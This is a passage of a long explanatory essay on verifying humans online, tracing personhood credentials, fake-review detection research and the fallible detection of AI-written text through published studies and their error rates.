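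Personhood credentials apply identity binding to people. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose that an issuer, such as a government, give each person at most one credential. The holder can use it to prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Each site sees a different pseudonym, and sites can't link the pseudonyms even if they cooperate with the issuer. The proposal relies on AI being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography.

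The limit gives the credential its value. A spammer banned from a site can buy another CAPTCHA solution for a tenth of a cent, but under this scheme would need another person's credential to return. Some people would surely rent theirs out, and the website couldn't tell, but if they charged $5, returning would cost the spammer 5,000 times as much.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge the main objections, that people without documents could lose access to much of the internet and that an issuer could silence someone by refusing a credential. They recommend having several issuers and keeping other ways to get access. Each additional issuer makes exclusion less likely but also lets one person hold more credentials, which weakens the limit.

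World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, issues a credential of this type after scanning a person's irises, and had signed up more than ten million people by 2025. Kenya suspended its scans in 2023 and Spain in 2024, both over privacy concerns. A 2024 EU law requires member states to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and these wallets could support similar proofs.

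So far these systems mostly coexist with puzzles. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite a finding that over a quarter of the million most popular websites use CAPTCHAs, and that 94% of those still use visual ones.

### A stable price, for a while

CAPTCHAs fail the first test of stability. Distorted text worked until about 2014, though programs solved individual puzzles much sooner. Programs were solving most of Google's image puzzles within two years of their introduction. Websites replaced these tests with new ones that they still called CAPTCHAs.

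There is little sign of a stable outcome either. A website can count the programs it blocks but not the ones it mistakes for people, and the trade in fake accounts and the services that supply it still exist. The price of a solution stayed at a few dollars per thousand for more than a decade because it depended on wages, not on how clever the puzzle was. Free models could now push the price close to zero.

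CAPTCHA designers lost even though they can choose the task and ask a suspicious visitor for more evidence. Anyone trying to detect AI text lacks these advantages and usually has only one finished text to judge. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would show only that a person was there to pass it, and that person could still paste in a review written by a chatbot.

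## Fake reviews, 2006 to 2026: from reading the text to checking the buyer

A CAPTCHA can show at best that a person is present, but a review site also needs to establish whether that person used the product and has no stake in its sales. In February 2004 an error on Amazon's Canadian site revealed the identities of some book reviewers, a number of whom were the books' own authors and publishers, as Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier recount in *Promotional Reviews* (2014). Researchers first tried to find such reviews by their wording, much as early spam filters did with email.

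### Learning from copied reviews

For *Opinion Spam and Analysis*, Jindal and Liu (2008) collected 5.8 million Amazon reviews by 2.1 million people. Some spam reviews were easy to recognise, such as advertisements, questions, and brand complaints that never mentioned the product. Jindal and Liu labelled 470 of these by hand and trained a model that reached an AUC of 98.7%, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen spam review higher than a randomly chosen other review. Guessing would give 50%.

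Invented opinions were much harder to detect. Jindal and Liu read a large number of reviews and could not reliably tell which were fake, so they had no labelled examples to train on. Instead they used copies, assuming a review was fake when nearly the same text appeared under different names, or under one name on different products. Two reviews counted as copies if they shared at least 90% of their two-word sequences. Among reviews of manufactured goods, 4,488 were such copies, or about 2%.

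A model trained to pick out the copies reached an AUC of 78% using everything known about the review, the reviewer and the product, but only 63% using the wording alone. Copies are also the easiest fakes to produce, and a site can find them by comparing texts, so it is hard to know how much the model had learned about fakes written from scratch. The reviewer's history was often little help, because 68% of reviewers had written only one review.

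### Fakes bought for a dollar each

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, commissioned fake reviews so they could be sure the reviews were fake. They paid 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar each to write a glowing review of one of 20 Chicago hotels, as if the hotel's marketing department had asked for it. They compared these with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, leaving out anyone's first review because those were more likely to be fake.

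Three students then judged 160 of the reviews. They were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time, and only the first did clearly better than chance. All three were too trusting and missed 64% to 81% of the fakes.

Software did far better. Like some spam filters, the classifier added up weights for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. Ott and colleagues trained it on reviews of 16 of the hotels and tested it on reviews of the other four, rotating the hotels until they had tested all 20. It was right 89.6% of the time, and 89.8% when it also counted words in psychological categories such as emotion.

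Its weights suggest that it relied on differences in word choice. Genuine reviews had more dollar signs and more words like "bathroom", "floor", "small" and "location", while the fakes had more of "luxury", "vacation", "my husband" and "Chicago". The paid writers had probably never seen the hotels, so they had few details and wrote about themselves and the trip. But as Mayzlin and colleagues pointed out, a hotel's own employee could write a fake full of accurate details about the building.

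### Why the score fell on Yelp

Yelp, a site where people review local businesses, has filtered out suspicious reviews since 2005 and lets the public see them, so Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, could try the same method on reviews that nobody had commissioned for research. They collected about 64,000 reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in the Chicago area. Yelp had filtered about 14% of the reviews. The tests below used equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

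| Trained on | Tested on | Evidence used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned fakes | Commissioned fakes | Words | 88–89% |
| Yelp | Yelp | Words | 64–69% |
| Commissioned fakes | Yelp | Words | 53–55% |
| Yelp | Yelp | Reviewer's behaviour | 83% |
| Yelp | Yelp | Words and behaviour | 84–86% |

One possible explanation is that the Yelp labels are wrong. Yelp's filter certainly removes some honest reviews and misses some fakes. If the classifier were 90% accurate and a share e of the labels were wrong at random, its measured accuracy would be 0.9 − 0.8e. More than a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to bring that down to 68%. Even this would not explain the third row, where a classifier trained on the commissioned fakes did little better than guessing on Yelp reviews. If fakes on Yelp read like the commissioned ones and only the labels were bad, that classifier should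 also have scored about 68%.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how far the vocabulary of fake reviews differed from that of genuine ones, and the gap was more than twice as large for the commissioned fakes as for Yelp's. The filtered reviews on Yelp mostly used the same words as the unfiltered ones, but overused a few, such as "nice", "deal" and "comfort". The people who wrote for a dollar had no reason to care whether anyone believed them, while someone who fakes reviews for a living, or for their own restaurant, knows the business and wants the review to stay up.

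The original accuracy of 89.8% would also look less impressive on a real site. The classifier wrongly flagged about 10% of genuine reviews and missed about 10% of fakes. If one review in seven is fake, roughly the share that Yelp filters, about 40% of the reviews the classifier flags would be genuine.

Behaviour was much better evidence than wording. About three-quarters of the people whose reviews Yelp had filtered had posted six or more reviews in a day, while 90% of other reviewers had never posted more than three in a day. The filtered reviewers also wrote shorter reviews, repeated themselves more and gave ratings that differed more from other people's. However, the 86% in the table measures agreement with Yelp's filter, which Mukherjee and colleagues suspected relied on behaviour too, so their score may partly come from rediscovering Yelp's method.

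### Who fakes reviews, and what a booking requirement does

Sites can also make fakes more expensive to post. In 2011, anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night there through Expedia in the previous six months, so a faker had to pay for a room and leave a credit card number. Mayzlin and colleagues compared the two sites' reviews of 2,931 hotels in medium-sized American cities.

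A simple comparison would have been misleading, because TripAdvisor's reviewers were harsher in general. The average hotel had 3.52 stars there and 3.95 on Expedia. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore calculated, for each hotel,

share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor − share of one- and two-star reviews on Expedia,

and checked whether this gap was larger for hotels whose neighbours had more reason to cheat. They expected small owners to cheat more. A company with 40 hotels risks the reputation of all of them when it fakes a review for one, while an owner with a single hotel has less to lose.

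The gap was 4.7 percentage points larger for hotels within half a kilometre of an independent hotel with a small owner than for hotels with no neighbour. That is about six extra bad reviews for a hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, the average number. The same method applied to five-star reviews suggested that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake reviews praising itself than a chain hotel with a large owner.

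TripAdvisor's users may simply like independent hotels more than Expedia's do, which would explain the extra praise. Differences in taste don't explain the bad reviews as easily, because TripAdvisor's users would have to dislike hotels for being close to an independent one. The method also can't detect faking that is equally common at all hotels, so it can't measure the total number of fake reviews.

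*Fake It till you make it* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) found a similar pattern among restaurants on Yelp, using the roughly 16% of reviews that Yelp had filtered as an approximate measure of fraud. Restaurants were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains cheated less. Restaurants facing more competition received more fake negative reviews. Data on businesses that Yelp had caught buying reviews in a sting operation gave the main results independent support, because those cases did not depend on the filter.

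In the profit condition, r is highest for a small business with a weak reputation, because one more good review makes the most difference there. Such a business also has the least to lose if someone finds out. Identity binding therefore works worst on the businesses with the strongest motive to cheat.

### How sellers bought verified purchases

Amazon marks a review as a "Verified Purchase" if the reviewer bought the product there. Sellers can get around this check by paying for the purchase as well as the review. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) tracked sellers doing this in private Facebook groups. On an average day in 2020, the study found about 23 such groups with around 16,000 members each, though many people probably belonged to more than one. Sellers posted an average of 568 review requests per group per day. The reviewer bought the product, left five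 stars and got a refund from the seller. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered a cash payment, averaging $6.24.

A seller who refunds a purchase gets most of the money back from Amazon, so the main cost is the product itself. He and colleagues put the full cost of one fake review at

P × (1 − λ + τ + f + a) + cash payment,

where P is the price, λ is the share of the price left after production costs, τ is sales tax (about 6.6%), f is the fee for sending the refund (2.9%) and a is Amazon's commission (8% or 15% in most categories).

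If a $25 product costs $15 to make, with an 8% commission and no cash payment, a fake review costs the seller about $19.40, including about $4.40 in tax and fees. Each genuine sale earns the seller $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs about $24.40 and each sale earns only $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews are therefore a better deal for sellers who spend less on making the product.

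Verification has made fakes far more expensive than the dollar that Ott and colleagues paid, but these prices don't deter a seller who expects even a few extra sales. Verification does more to prevent attacks on competitors. A seller who wants to post a verified one-star review of a rival's $25 product has to pay the rival the full price, and any sales the rival loses may go to some other seller.

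He and colleagues followed about 1,500 products that bought reviews between October 2019 and June 2020. Most were not new, and the average rating was already 4.4 stars. Once a seller started buying, the number of reviews per week nearly doubled and the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5. Estimated sales, including purchases by paid reviewers, rose from about 16 to 20 a week. To see how much of this rise the reviews caused, the team used a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products that had bought reviews just before the deletions did not get the usual boost in ratings, and comparing them with the others showed that fake reviews substantially increased sales.

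Ratings fell within weeks, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70% after sellers stopped buying reviews. For products less than 60 days old, more than a fifth of ratings were one star two months later. A good product that needed a few reviews to get started would have kept its high ratings, so these products were probably worse than buyers had expected.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of these products, compared with 23% for similar products whose sellers were not seen buying reviews. It seems to have chosen fairly well which reviews to delete, but it acted slowly. Half of the deleted reviews had been up for at least 53 days, while half of the buying campaigns lasted six days or less. The verified label made no difference to whether Amazon deleted a review.

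By the time a fake review is deleted, the seller has already benefited from it. The products kept their improved positions in Amazon's search results for months, and the researchers saw no sign that Amazon banned their sellers. Amazon later said, in September 2021, that it had banned about 600 Chinese brands over review abuse and other violations, and in 2022 it sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups. A ban costs a seller much more than a deletion does, because the seller loses all future sales on the site. Sellers of spam-advertised drugs similarly lost their income when a bank closed their account.

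### Finding buyers of reviews through shared reviewers

Sellers who recruit reviewers from the same groups end up with many of the same people. In 2022 He, Hollenbeck, Proserpio and two colleagues published a detection method in *PNAS* that uses this overlap. It builds a network of products, linking two when the same person has reviewed both. Products whose sellers bought reviews formed tight clusters in this network.

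A rough calculation shows why. Suppose two sellers each buy 50 reviews from a group of 16,000 people. They will share an average of 50 × 50 ÷ 16,000, or about 0.16, reviewers, so roughly one pair of sellers in seven will have at least one reviewer in common. If two honest products each get 50 reviews from 100 million customers at random, the average is 0.000025, or one pair in 40,000. Real customers don't buy at random, since someone who reviews a tent may well review a sleeping bag. But the difference is so large that the clusters can still stand out, especially when hundreds of sellers use the same group.

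The researchers could train this method on products whose sellers they had seen buying reviews. Earlier work had relied on duplicate reviews, commissioned fakes or a site's own filter. Network measures were highly predictive, and a version that looked for clusters without using labelled examples also worked well.

A seller can reword a review with almost no effort, but finding reviewers whom no other cheat is using is difficult. It takes effort to find people willing to post fake reviews, which is why the groups exist. Amazon also requires reviewers to have spent at least $50 on the site in the past year, so using a new account for every review is expensive. The evidence comes from one site and one kind of market, though. Hacked accounts or a much larger pool of reviewers would leave fewer links, and a seller who asks a dozen friends for reviews may leave none.

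### Reviews written by machines

In a 2017 study, Yuanshun Yao and colleagues at the University of Chicago trained a neural network on Yelp reviews and had it write new ones character by character. Readers could not reliably tell these from real reviews and found them almost as useful. The team could still detect them because the network did not quite reproduce how often each character appears in human writing. An attacker could have reduced this difference with a larger model, but that would have been expensive in 2017.

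Language models soon made convincing fake reviews easy to produce. In 2025 Weiyao Meng and colleagues asked people to tell real product reviews from ones written by a modern language model, and the participants were right 50.8% of the time. Language models did no better at the same task. Ott's three student judges had been nearly as bad at spotting fakes written by people, so readers' accuracy had little room to fall. Software that relied on the habits of human fakers was more vulnerable, since a model can produce details such as the size of the bathroom without anyone having visited the hotel.

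How much this matters depends on what the site requires. At the price assumed earlier for spam, 40 cents per million tokens, a model can write more than 6,000 reviews of 150 tokens each for 40 cents. On an open site, where writing used to be a large part of the cost of a fake, this reduces k to little more than the cost of accounts. On Amazon, the fake review in the example still costs about $19, because the seller has to give away the product even if a model writes the text.

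Estimates of the share of reviews written by AI are still fairly low. Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, examined nearly 30,000 reviews of 500 popular Amazon products in 2025 and classified about 3% as AI-generated. Of those, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others. The Transparency Company, which also sells detection, looked at 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services in 2024. It judged about 14% likely to be fake, and about 3% of the total to be partly or wholly AI-written. Both companies benefit from concern about fakes, and detectors may miss text that a person has edited.

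An AI-written review is also not necessarily fake. Pangram found that 93% of the AI-generated reviews on Amazon carried the verified label. Some of the reviewers may have received refunds, but others probably just wanted help with their writing. Amazon and Trustpilot, another large review site, allow people to use AI if the review reflects a genuine experience, while Yelp wants reviewers to write their own text. Amazon and Trustpilot in effect made the same choice as Google did for web pages, and for a similar reason. Shoppers want to know whether the blender broke, and who or what wrote the review matters little to them.

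### Fake-review law

Early penalties were small. Lifestyle Lift, a cosmetic surgery company, paid $300,000 in 2009 to settle claims in New York that it had posted fake reviews of itself. A few years later, New York authorities fined 19 firms a total of $350,000, or about $18,000 each, according to MetroMBA's *BU, Harvard Professors Publish Research on Fraudulent Yelp Reviews*. In 2012 Britain's advertising regulator told TripAdvisor to stop describing its reviews as "honest, real, or trusted", because it could not be sure they were.

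The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first case over paid reviews on an independent shopping site in 2019, against a seller of weight-loss supplements on Amazon. The settlement set a judgment of $12.8 million but suspended most of it once the seller had paid $50,000.

An FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones attributed to people who don't exist. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, which covers the refund trade on Facebook. The FTC can seek a penalty for each violation, up to $53,088 in 2025, from a business that knew or should have known it was breaking the rule. At that maximum, a fake review that earns a seller $20 would be unprofitable even if the chance of being fined were only one in 2,600.

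For many sellers the chance may be lower still. Using American trademark records, He and colleagues traced about 70% of the products in their study to a seller, and 84% of those sellers were in China, where an American agency has trouble collecting fines. The rule does not make a site liable merely for hosting fake reviews. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations. The same month it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that it had accused in 2024 of helping customers produce fake reviews in bulk. The FTC seems to have decided to pursue businesses that use fake reviews and leave general writing tools alone.

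British law puts more of the burden on the sites. Since April 2025, any business that publishes reviews has had to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. Before it used these powers on reviews, it obtained promises from Google in January 2025 and Amazon in June to act faster against fakes and punish businesses that buy them, ending an investigation begun under older law in 2020. A duty on sites avoids the problem of foreign sellers, since Amazon can close a seller's account wherever the seller lives. But to judge whether a site's steps are working, a regulator needs some way to count the fakes that remain.

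### Counting only what the platforms catch

Amazon said it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, and Trustpilot removed 4.5 million, about 7% of those submitted. TripAdvisor reported 1.3 million fake reviews for 2022 (4.4% of submissions) and 2.7 million for 2024 (almost 9%).

The number of fakes TripAdvisor caught doubled, which could mean that there were twice as many or that it caught twice as large a share of them. Readers care about the fakes that stayed up, which the figures don't include. TripAdvisor missed 300,000 fakes in 2024 if it caught 90% of them, and 2.7 million if it caught half.

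Detecting fake reviews from their wording has failed the first test of stability. The method was never reliable outside the laboratory, even before language models improved. Checking purchases has lasted longer and still makes fakes more expensive, but sellers found they could buy proof of purchase too. Network detection may hold up better because it depends on how sellers recruit people, though nobody has yet published long-term results on how well it works once sellers know about it.

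There is no good evidence of a stable outcome either. The share of restaurant reviews that Yelp filtered grew significantly over the years that Luca and Zervas studied, and no later data series measures how many fake reviews readers see. A shop's closest equivalent to an email spam report is a one-star review from a disappointed buyer, written after fake reviews have led that buyer to make the purchase.

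## Detecting AI text from its wording, 2019 to 2024

A shop can check whether a reviewer bought the product, but a teacher with a finished essay often has only its words to go on. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers and companies built two main kinds of detector that worked from wording alone. Some measured how predictable a text was to a language model, and others learned from labelled examples, as spam filters do. Most of the language models involved are now obsolete, and the error rates from those years are weak evidence of how well the detectors on sale in 2026 work.

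### Measuring how predictable each word is

A detector can use a language model to calculate how likely each word of a text was, given the words before it. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) shows the results to human readers by colouring each word green if it was among the model's ten most likely choices, yellow if it was in the top 100, red if it was in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise. Text generators mostly stick to likely words, because unlikely ones soon make a text incoherent. Words from outside the top 100 appeared about 2.4 times as often in the study's human-written texts as in its generated ones.

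Thirty-five students correctly told real articles from generated ones 54% of the time without the colours, barely better than chance, and 72% of the time with the colours and a short tutorial.

Many detectors used perplexity, which sums up a whole text in one number. For a text of n words, multiply the words' probabilities together, take the nth root and divide 1 by the result. A predictable text has a low perplexity. Here are two ways to continue a sentence that begins "I look", with invented probabilities:

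| Continuation | Probability of each word | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward to hearing from | 0.4, 0.98, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.063 | 2 |
| like a wet dog | 0.1, 0.4, 0.005, 0.5 | 0.0001 | 10 |

A detector that flagged any text with a perplexity below 5 would flag the first continuation and pass the second. Real detectors need far more than four words, but the example shows that this method can wrongly flag human writing, since people were ending letters with the first continuation long before language models existed.

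Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, used predictability in a less direct way. A model tends to rate its own text as more likely than slightly reworded versions of it, while a person's text has no such consistent advantage. The method has three steps:

1. A second language model produces up to 100 variants of the passage, replacing about 15% of the words each time.
2. The model suspected of writing the passage calculates the log probability of the original and of every variant.
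3. The detector subtracts the variants' average from the original's value and divides by the variants' standard deviation. A high result suggests that the model wrote the passage.

Suppose a passage has a log probability of −200, while its variants average −212 with a standard deviation of 4. The passage is 3 standard deviations above that average, which suggests AI wrote it. If a second passage has a log probability of −260 and its variants average −261 with the same standard deviation, it is only 0.25 standard deviations above the average, so a person probably wrote it.

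Mitchell and colleagues reported results as AUROC (the same measure as AUC in the fake-review studies), which here is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one. On news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind. However, it was less accurate when it used probabilities from a model other than the one that wrote the text, and OpenAI did not provide ChatGPT's. Scoring all the variants also took a lot of computing, which *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoided by judging each token separately.

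### Learning from labelled examples

Developers build the other kind of detector by collecting texts they know to be human-written or AI-written, adjusting a language model until it separates the two groups, and choosing a threshold. OpenAI did this in 2019 to detect text from GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, starting from a language model called RoBERTa.

A trained detector can pick up any difference between the human and AI texts it learns from, including differences that have nothing to do with AI. If the human texts were mostly about football and the AI texts mostly about cooking, it could learn to flag writing about cooking. OpenAI reduced this risk in a later detector by pairing human and AI texts on the same topic. But it is hard to collect examples of every kind of writing. In tests by Mitchell and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors did about as well as DetectGPT on English news,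 but they did clearly worse on medical writing and failed on German.

### OpenAI withdraws its classifier

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI published a free detector meant to recognise text from many companies' models. OpenAI set the detector's threshold high to limit false positives. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that the detector still wrongly flagged 9% of the human text in a "challenge set" of English texts, and caught 26% of the AI text. If the two kinds of text were equally common, about a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

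The name suggests that these texts were harder than average, so the detector may have done better on ordinary ones. But OpenAI warned that the detector was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and that some texts contain no evidence of who wrote them, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whether a person or an AI writes it.

OpenAI withdrew its detector on 20 July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy" and said it was researching provenance instead. The withdrawal hurt confidence in detection generally, because OpenAI knew more about ChatGPT than any other company. But it was weak evidence that detection was impossible, since several commercial detectors were catching almost all ordinary ChatGPT text by 2024.

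### False accusations against non-native writers

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven popular detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-written, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one.

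The 18 essays had lower perplexity than the others. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar, which makes their next word easier to predict. But the two groups of essays also differed in topic and writers' ages, so comparing them can't show that language caused the gap.

A second experiment gives better evidence because it tested the same essays before and after ChatGPT reworded them. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the wording of the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. The detectors were responding to plain wording, so using AI made the TOEFL essays less likely to be classified as AI-written. Liang and colleagues noted that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was four years old.

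Later detectors did much better on the same 91 TOEFL essays. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) gives a false-positive rate of zero for Pangram's detector and 7.7% for an updated version of GPTZero, a competitor. GPTZero's rate falls to 1.1%, or one essay, if a verdict of "possible AI" doesn't count as a flag. With only 91 essays, Pangram's true rate could have been 3% or more. But Pangram's detector also flagged none of 3,907 essays by younger English learners and 0.09% of 5,600 by students at Asian universities. Pangram ran these tests itself. It kept the TOEFL essays out of its training data and credited the result to the mix of texts in that data.

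Other evidence suggests that the bias depends on the detector and the length of the text. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Schnell describes a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no sign of bias against non-native writers, but they had an easier task than a detector that has to judge any text.

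Older and simpler detectors still often mistake formal human prose for AI text. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Four basic measures of predictability flagged almost every manuscript. The RoBERTa detector from 2019 flagged 93%, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and Binoculars, which compares probabilities from different language models, flagged almost none. One of the researchers works for the editing company.

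Park and colleagues also tested the manuscripts after native speakers had edited them, which should have reduced the false positives if non-native English were the main cause. The false positive rate fell from 17% to 8% for a detector called MAGE but rose from 25% to 32% for Fast-DetectGPT, and the basic measures still flagged nearly every manuscript. Academic style, or a threshold chosen for other kinds of writing, probably explains many of these errors. Native speakers who write formally could be wrongly flagged too.

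### An argument that detection must fail

These errors might only mean that the detectors needed improvement. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that improvement would eventually stop helping. Their argument uses the total variation distance, TV, which also sets the minimum error rate of any detector. It is half the sum, over every possible text x, of the difference between the probability that an AI writes it and the probability that a person does:

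TV = ½ × Σ |P(x from AI) − P(x from a person)|.

Suppose there were only three possible texts. An AI writes them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and people write them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and TV is half their sum, or 0.2. A detector that flags only the first text catches 70% of AI writing and wrongly flags 50% of human writing. The gap between these two rates is 20 percentage points, and no other rule gives a larger gap.

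The same limit holds for any number of texts. The share of AI text that a detector catches can't exceed its false-positive rate plus TV. At a TV of 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human text can catch at most 21% of AI text. Averaging this limit over every possible false-positive rate from 0 to 1, and never letting the share caught exceed 100%, gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, which is closer to guessing than to reliable detection. Catching 90% of AI text with a false-positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

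The formula is correct for any two sources of text, but it doesn't give the value of TV or show how TV will change. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that TV shrinks as models get better at imitating people, and they acknowledged that this was hard to test. They could measure TV exactly only with small networks trained on artificial three-token sequences. For real text, they compared four sizes of GPT-2 after sorting the vocabulary into just five groups. TV fell as the models grew in both experiments, but neither shows much about a product like ChatGPT. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) states the assumption more confidently, calling detection a "transient phenomenon" and describing convergence with human writing as the goal of training.

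Sadasivan and colleagues also tested detectors on AI text that software had reworded. At a 1% false-positive rate, rewording reduced the share of AI text that one of OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors caught from 100% to 60%. For detectors like DetectGPT, AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.252, so they usually scored reworded AI text as more human than human text. But human raters thought only about 70% of the reworded passages preserved the original content well.

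### The reply that more text restores detection

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the formula but pointed out that it applies to a single sample. If a detector has several independent samples from the same source, it can combine weak evidence from each. The TV between whole collections then approaches 1, however small it is for one sample, unless the two sources are identical. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to

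(1/δ²) × log(1 ÷ (1 − ε)),

where δ is the TV for one sample and ε is the desired AUROC. With a δ of 0.2 and a target of 0.95, this comes to 25 × 3, or 75. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so the true number could be quite different, but halving δ always requires four times as many samples.

In one of their experiments, giving a simple detector two passages at a time instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second passage should have raised it to only about 0.81, so something else about the test probably helped. In their other experiments, longer texts were also easier to classify, even after rewording.

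A sample can be a single sentence, but the sentences in an essay share a topic and a style, so a 75-sentence essay doesn't provide 75 independent samples. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to samples that aren't independent and found that a detector then needs more text. The reply works best for something like a social media account with hundreds of posts, all from the same person or the same bot.

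A teacher with one essay is in a much weaker position. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that a detector's designers can generate as much AI text as they need to study a model, but usually don't know how the student writes. Both sides' calculations assume an ideal detector with an accurate model of how people write. If a real detector misclassifies one student's plain style as AI, testing ten of that student's essays will only strengthen the wrong result.

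### Testing the assumptions on real models

Nobody can measure TV directly for real prose, but a detector's results set a minimum for it. If a detector catches 99% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text, TV must be at least 0.94 for those texts. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides the results needed to calculate this minimum. The researchers collected about 15,000 human texts of eight kinds, including news, recipes and poems, and had 11 models write texts with the same titles. They then tested 12 detectors, setting each threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human texts. The table shows the percentage of AI text that five of the detectors caught.

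| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral, base version | Mistral, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on GPT-2 | 96.3 | 53.7 | 33.8 | 47.6 | 60.5 |
| Binoculars | 68.9 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 62.3 | 91.7 |
| GPTZero | 38.8 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 28.9 | 95.6 |
| Originality | 99.1 | 98.2 | 89.9 | 71.0 | 95.5 |
| Winston | 47.6 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 46.1 | 94.9 |

GPT-4 wrote far better than GPT-2, yet the best detector for each caught about 99% of its text. The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text was therefore at least 0.94 for both models, and it showed no sign of the collapse the impossibility argument predicted.

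The two Mistral columns help explain why. A base model has learned only to continue text, most of it written by people. Companies then train it further to follow instructions and give answers users like, which produces the chat version. All five detectors caught more of the chat version's text than of the base version's. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports the same pattern across eight versions of a model. Its detector was least accurate on the base version, at 97.3%, and made no errors on some of the others. The further training probably gives models a narrower, more recognisable style.

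Results from base models give some support to the assumption that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text shrinks as models improve. DetectGPT's AUROC on Wikipedia paragraphs fell from 0.99 for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 to 0.79 for GPT-NeoX. However, Mitchell and colleagues doubted that TV depended strongly on model size, and the decline might also reflect DetectGPT's own limits.

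Sadasivan and colleagues may have been right about models trained purely to imitate human text, but most people used chat models, which companies had trained to be helpful. For these models, Chakraborty and colleagues were right to assume that some difference from human text would remain. Their argument also requires several independent samples from the same source. Whether these are available depends on who is checking and what they are checking, and teachers often don't have them. Someone could still train a future model specifically to write like a person.

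### Unfamiliar models and altered text

RAID also showed how quickly a detector could go out of date. The RoBERTa detector in the table caught 96% of the text from GPT-2, whose output it was trained on, but only 34% from GPT-4. GPTZero, by contrast, caught nearly all of ChatGPT's text but missed most of GPT-2's, probably because its makers had concentrated on the newer models. Changing how a model picked its words reduced accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. On news articles, some detectors went from catching everything to catching nothing when both the model and its settings changed.

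Accuracy also depended on the threshold for flagging text as AI-written. Dugan and colleagues found that detectors could match the high accuracy that companies advertised, but often only by wrongly flagging a lot of human text. ZeroGPT, another commercial detector, had a false-positive rate of at least 16.9% whatever the threshold.

They also altered the AI texts in 11 ways, without tailoring the changes to any detector. One alteration cut Originality's detection rate from 85% to 9% and Binoculars's from 80% to 38%, but barely affected GPTZero's. Another cut Binoculars's rate to 44% but raised Originality's to 97%. So a student who altered an AI-written essay without knowing which detector the school used could make detection more likely.

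That uncertainty protects a detector only while evaders can't test their texts on it. Anyone with access to a detector can run such tests, much as spammers did with Hotmail's filter. Mitchell later told a seminar at the Hoover Institution that "evasion might just be easier than detection". Dugan and colleagues opposed using detectors to punish people, at least until developers had better ways to evaluate the detectors.

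## Commercial detectors and rewriting tools, 2025 to 2026

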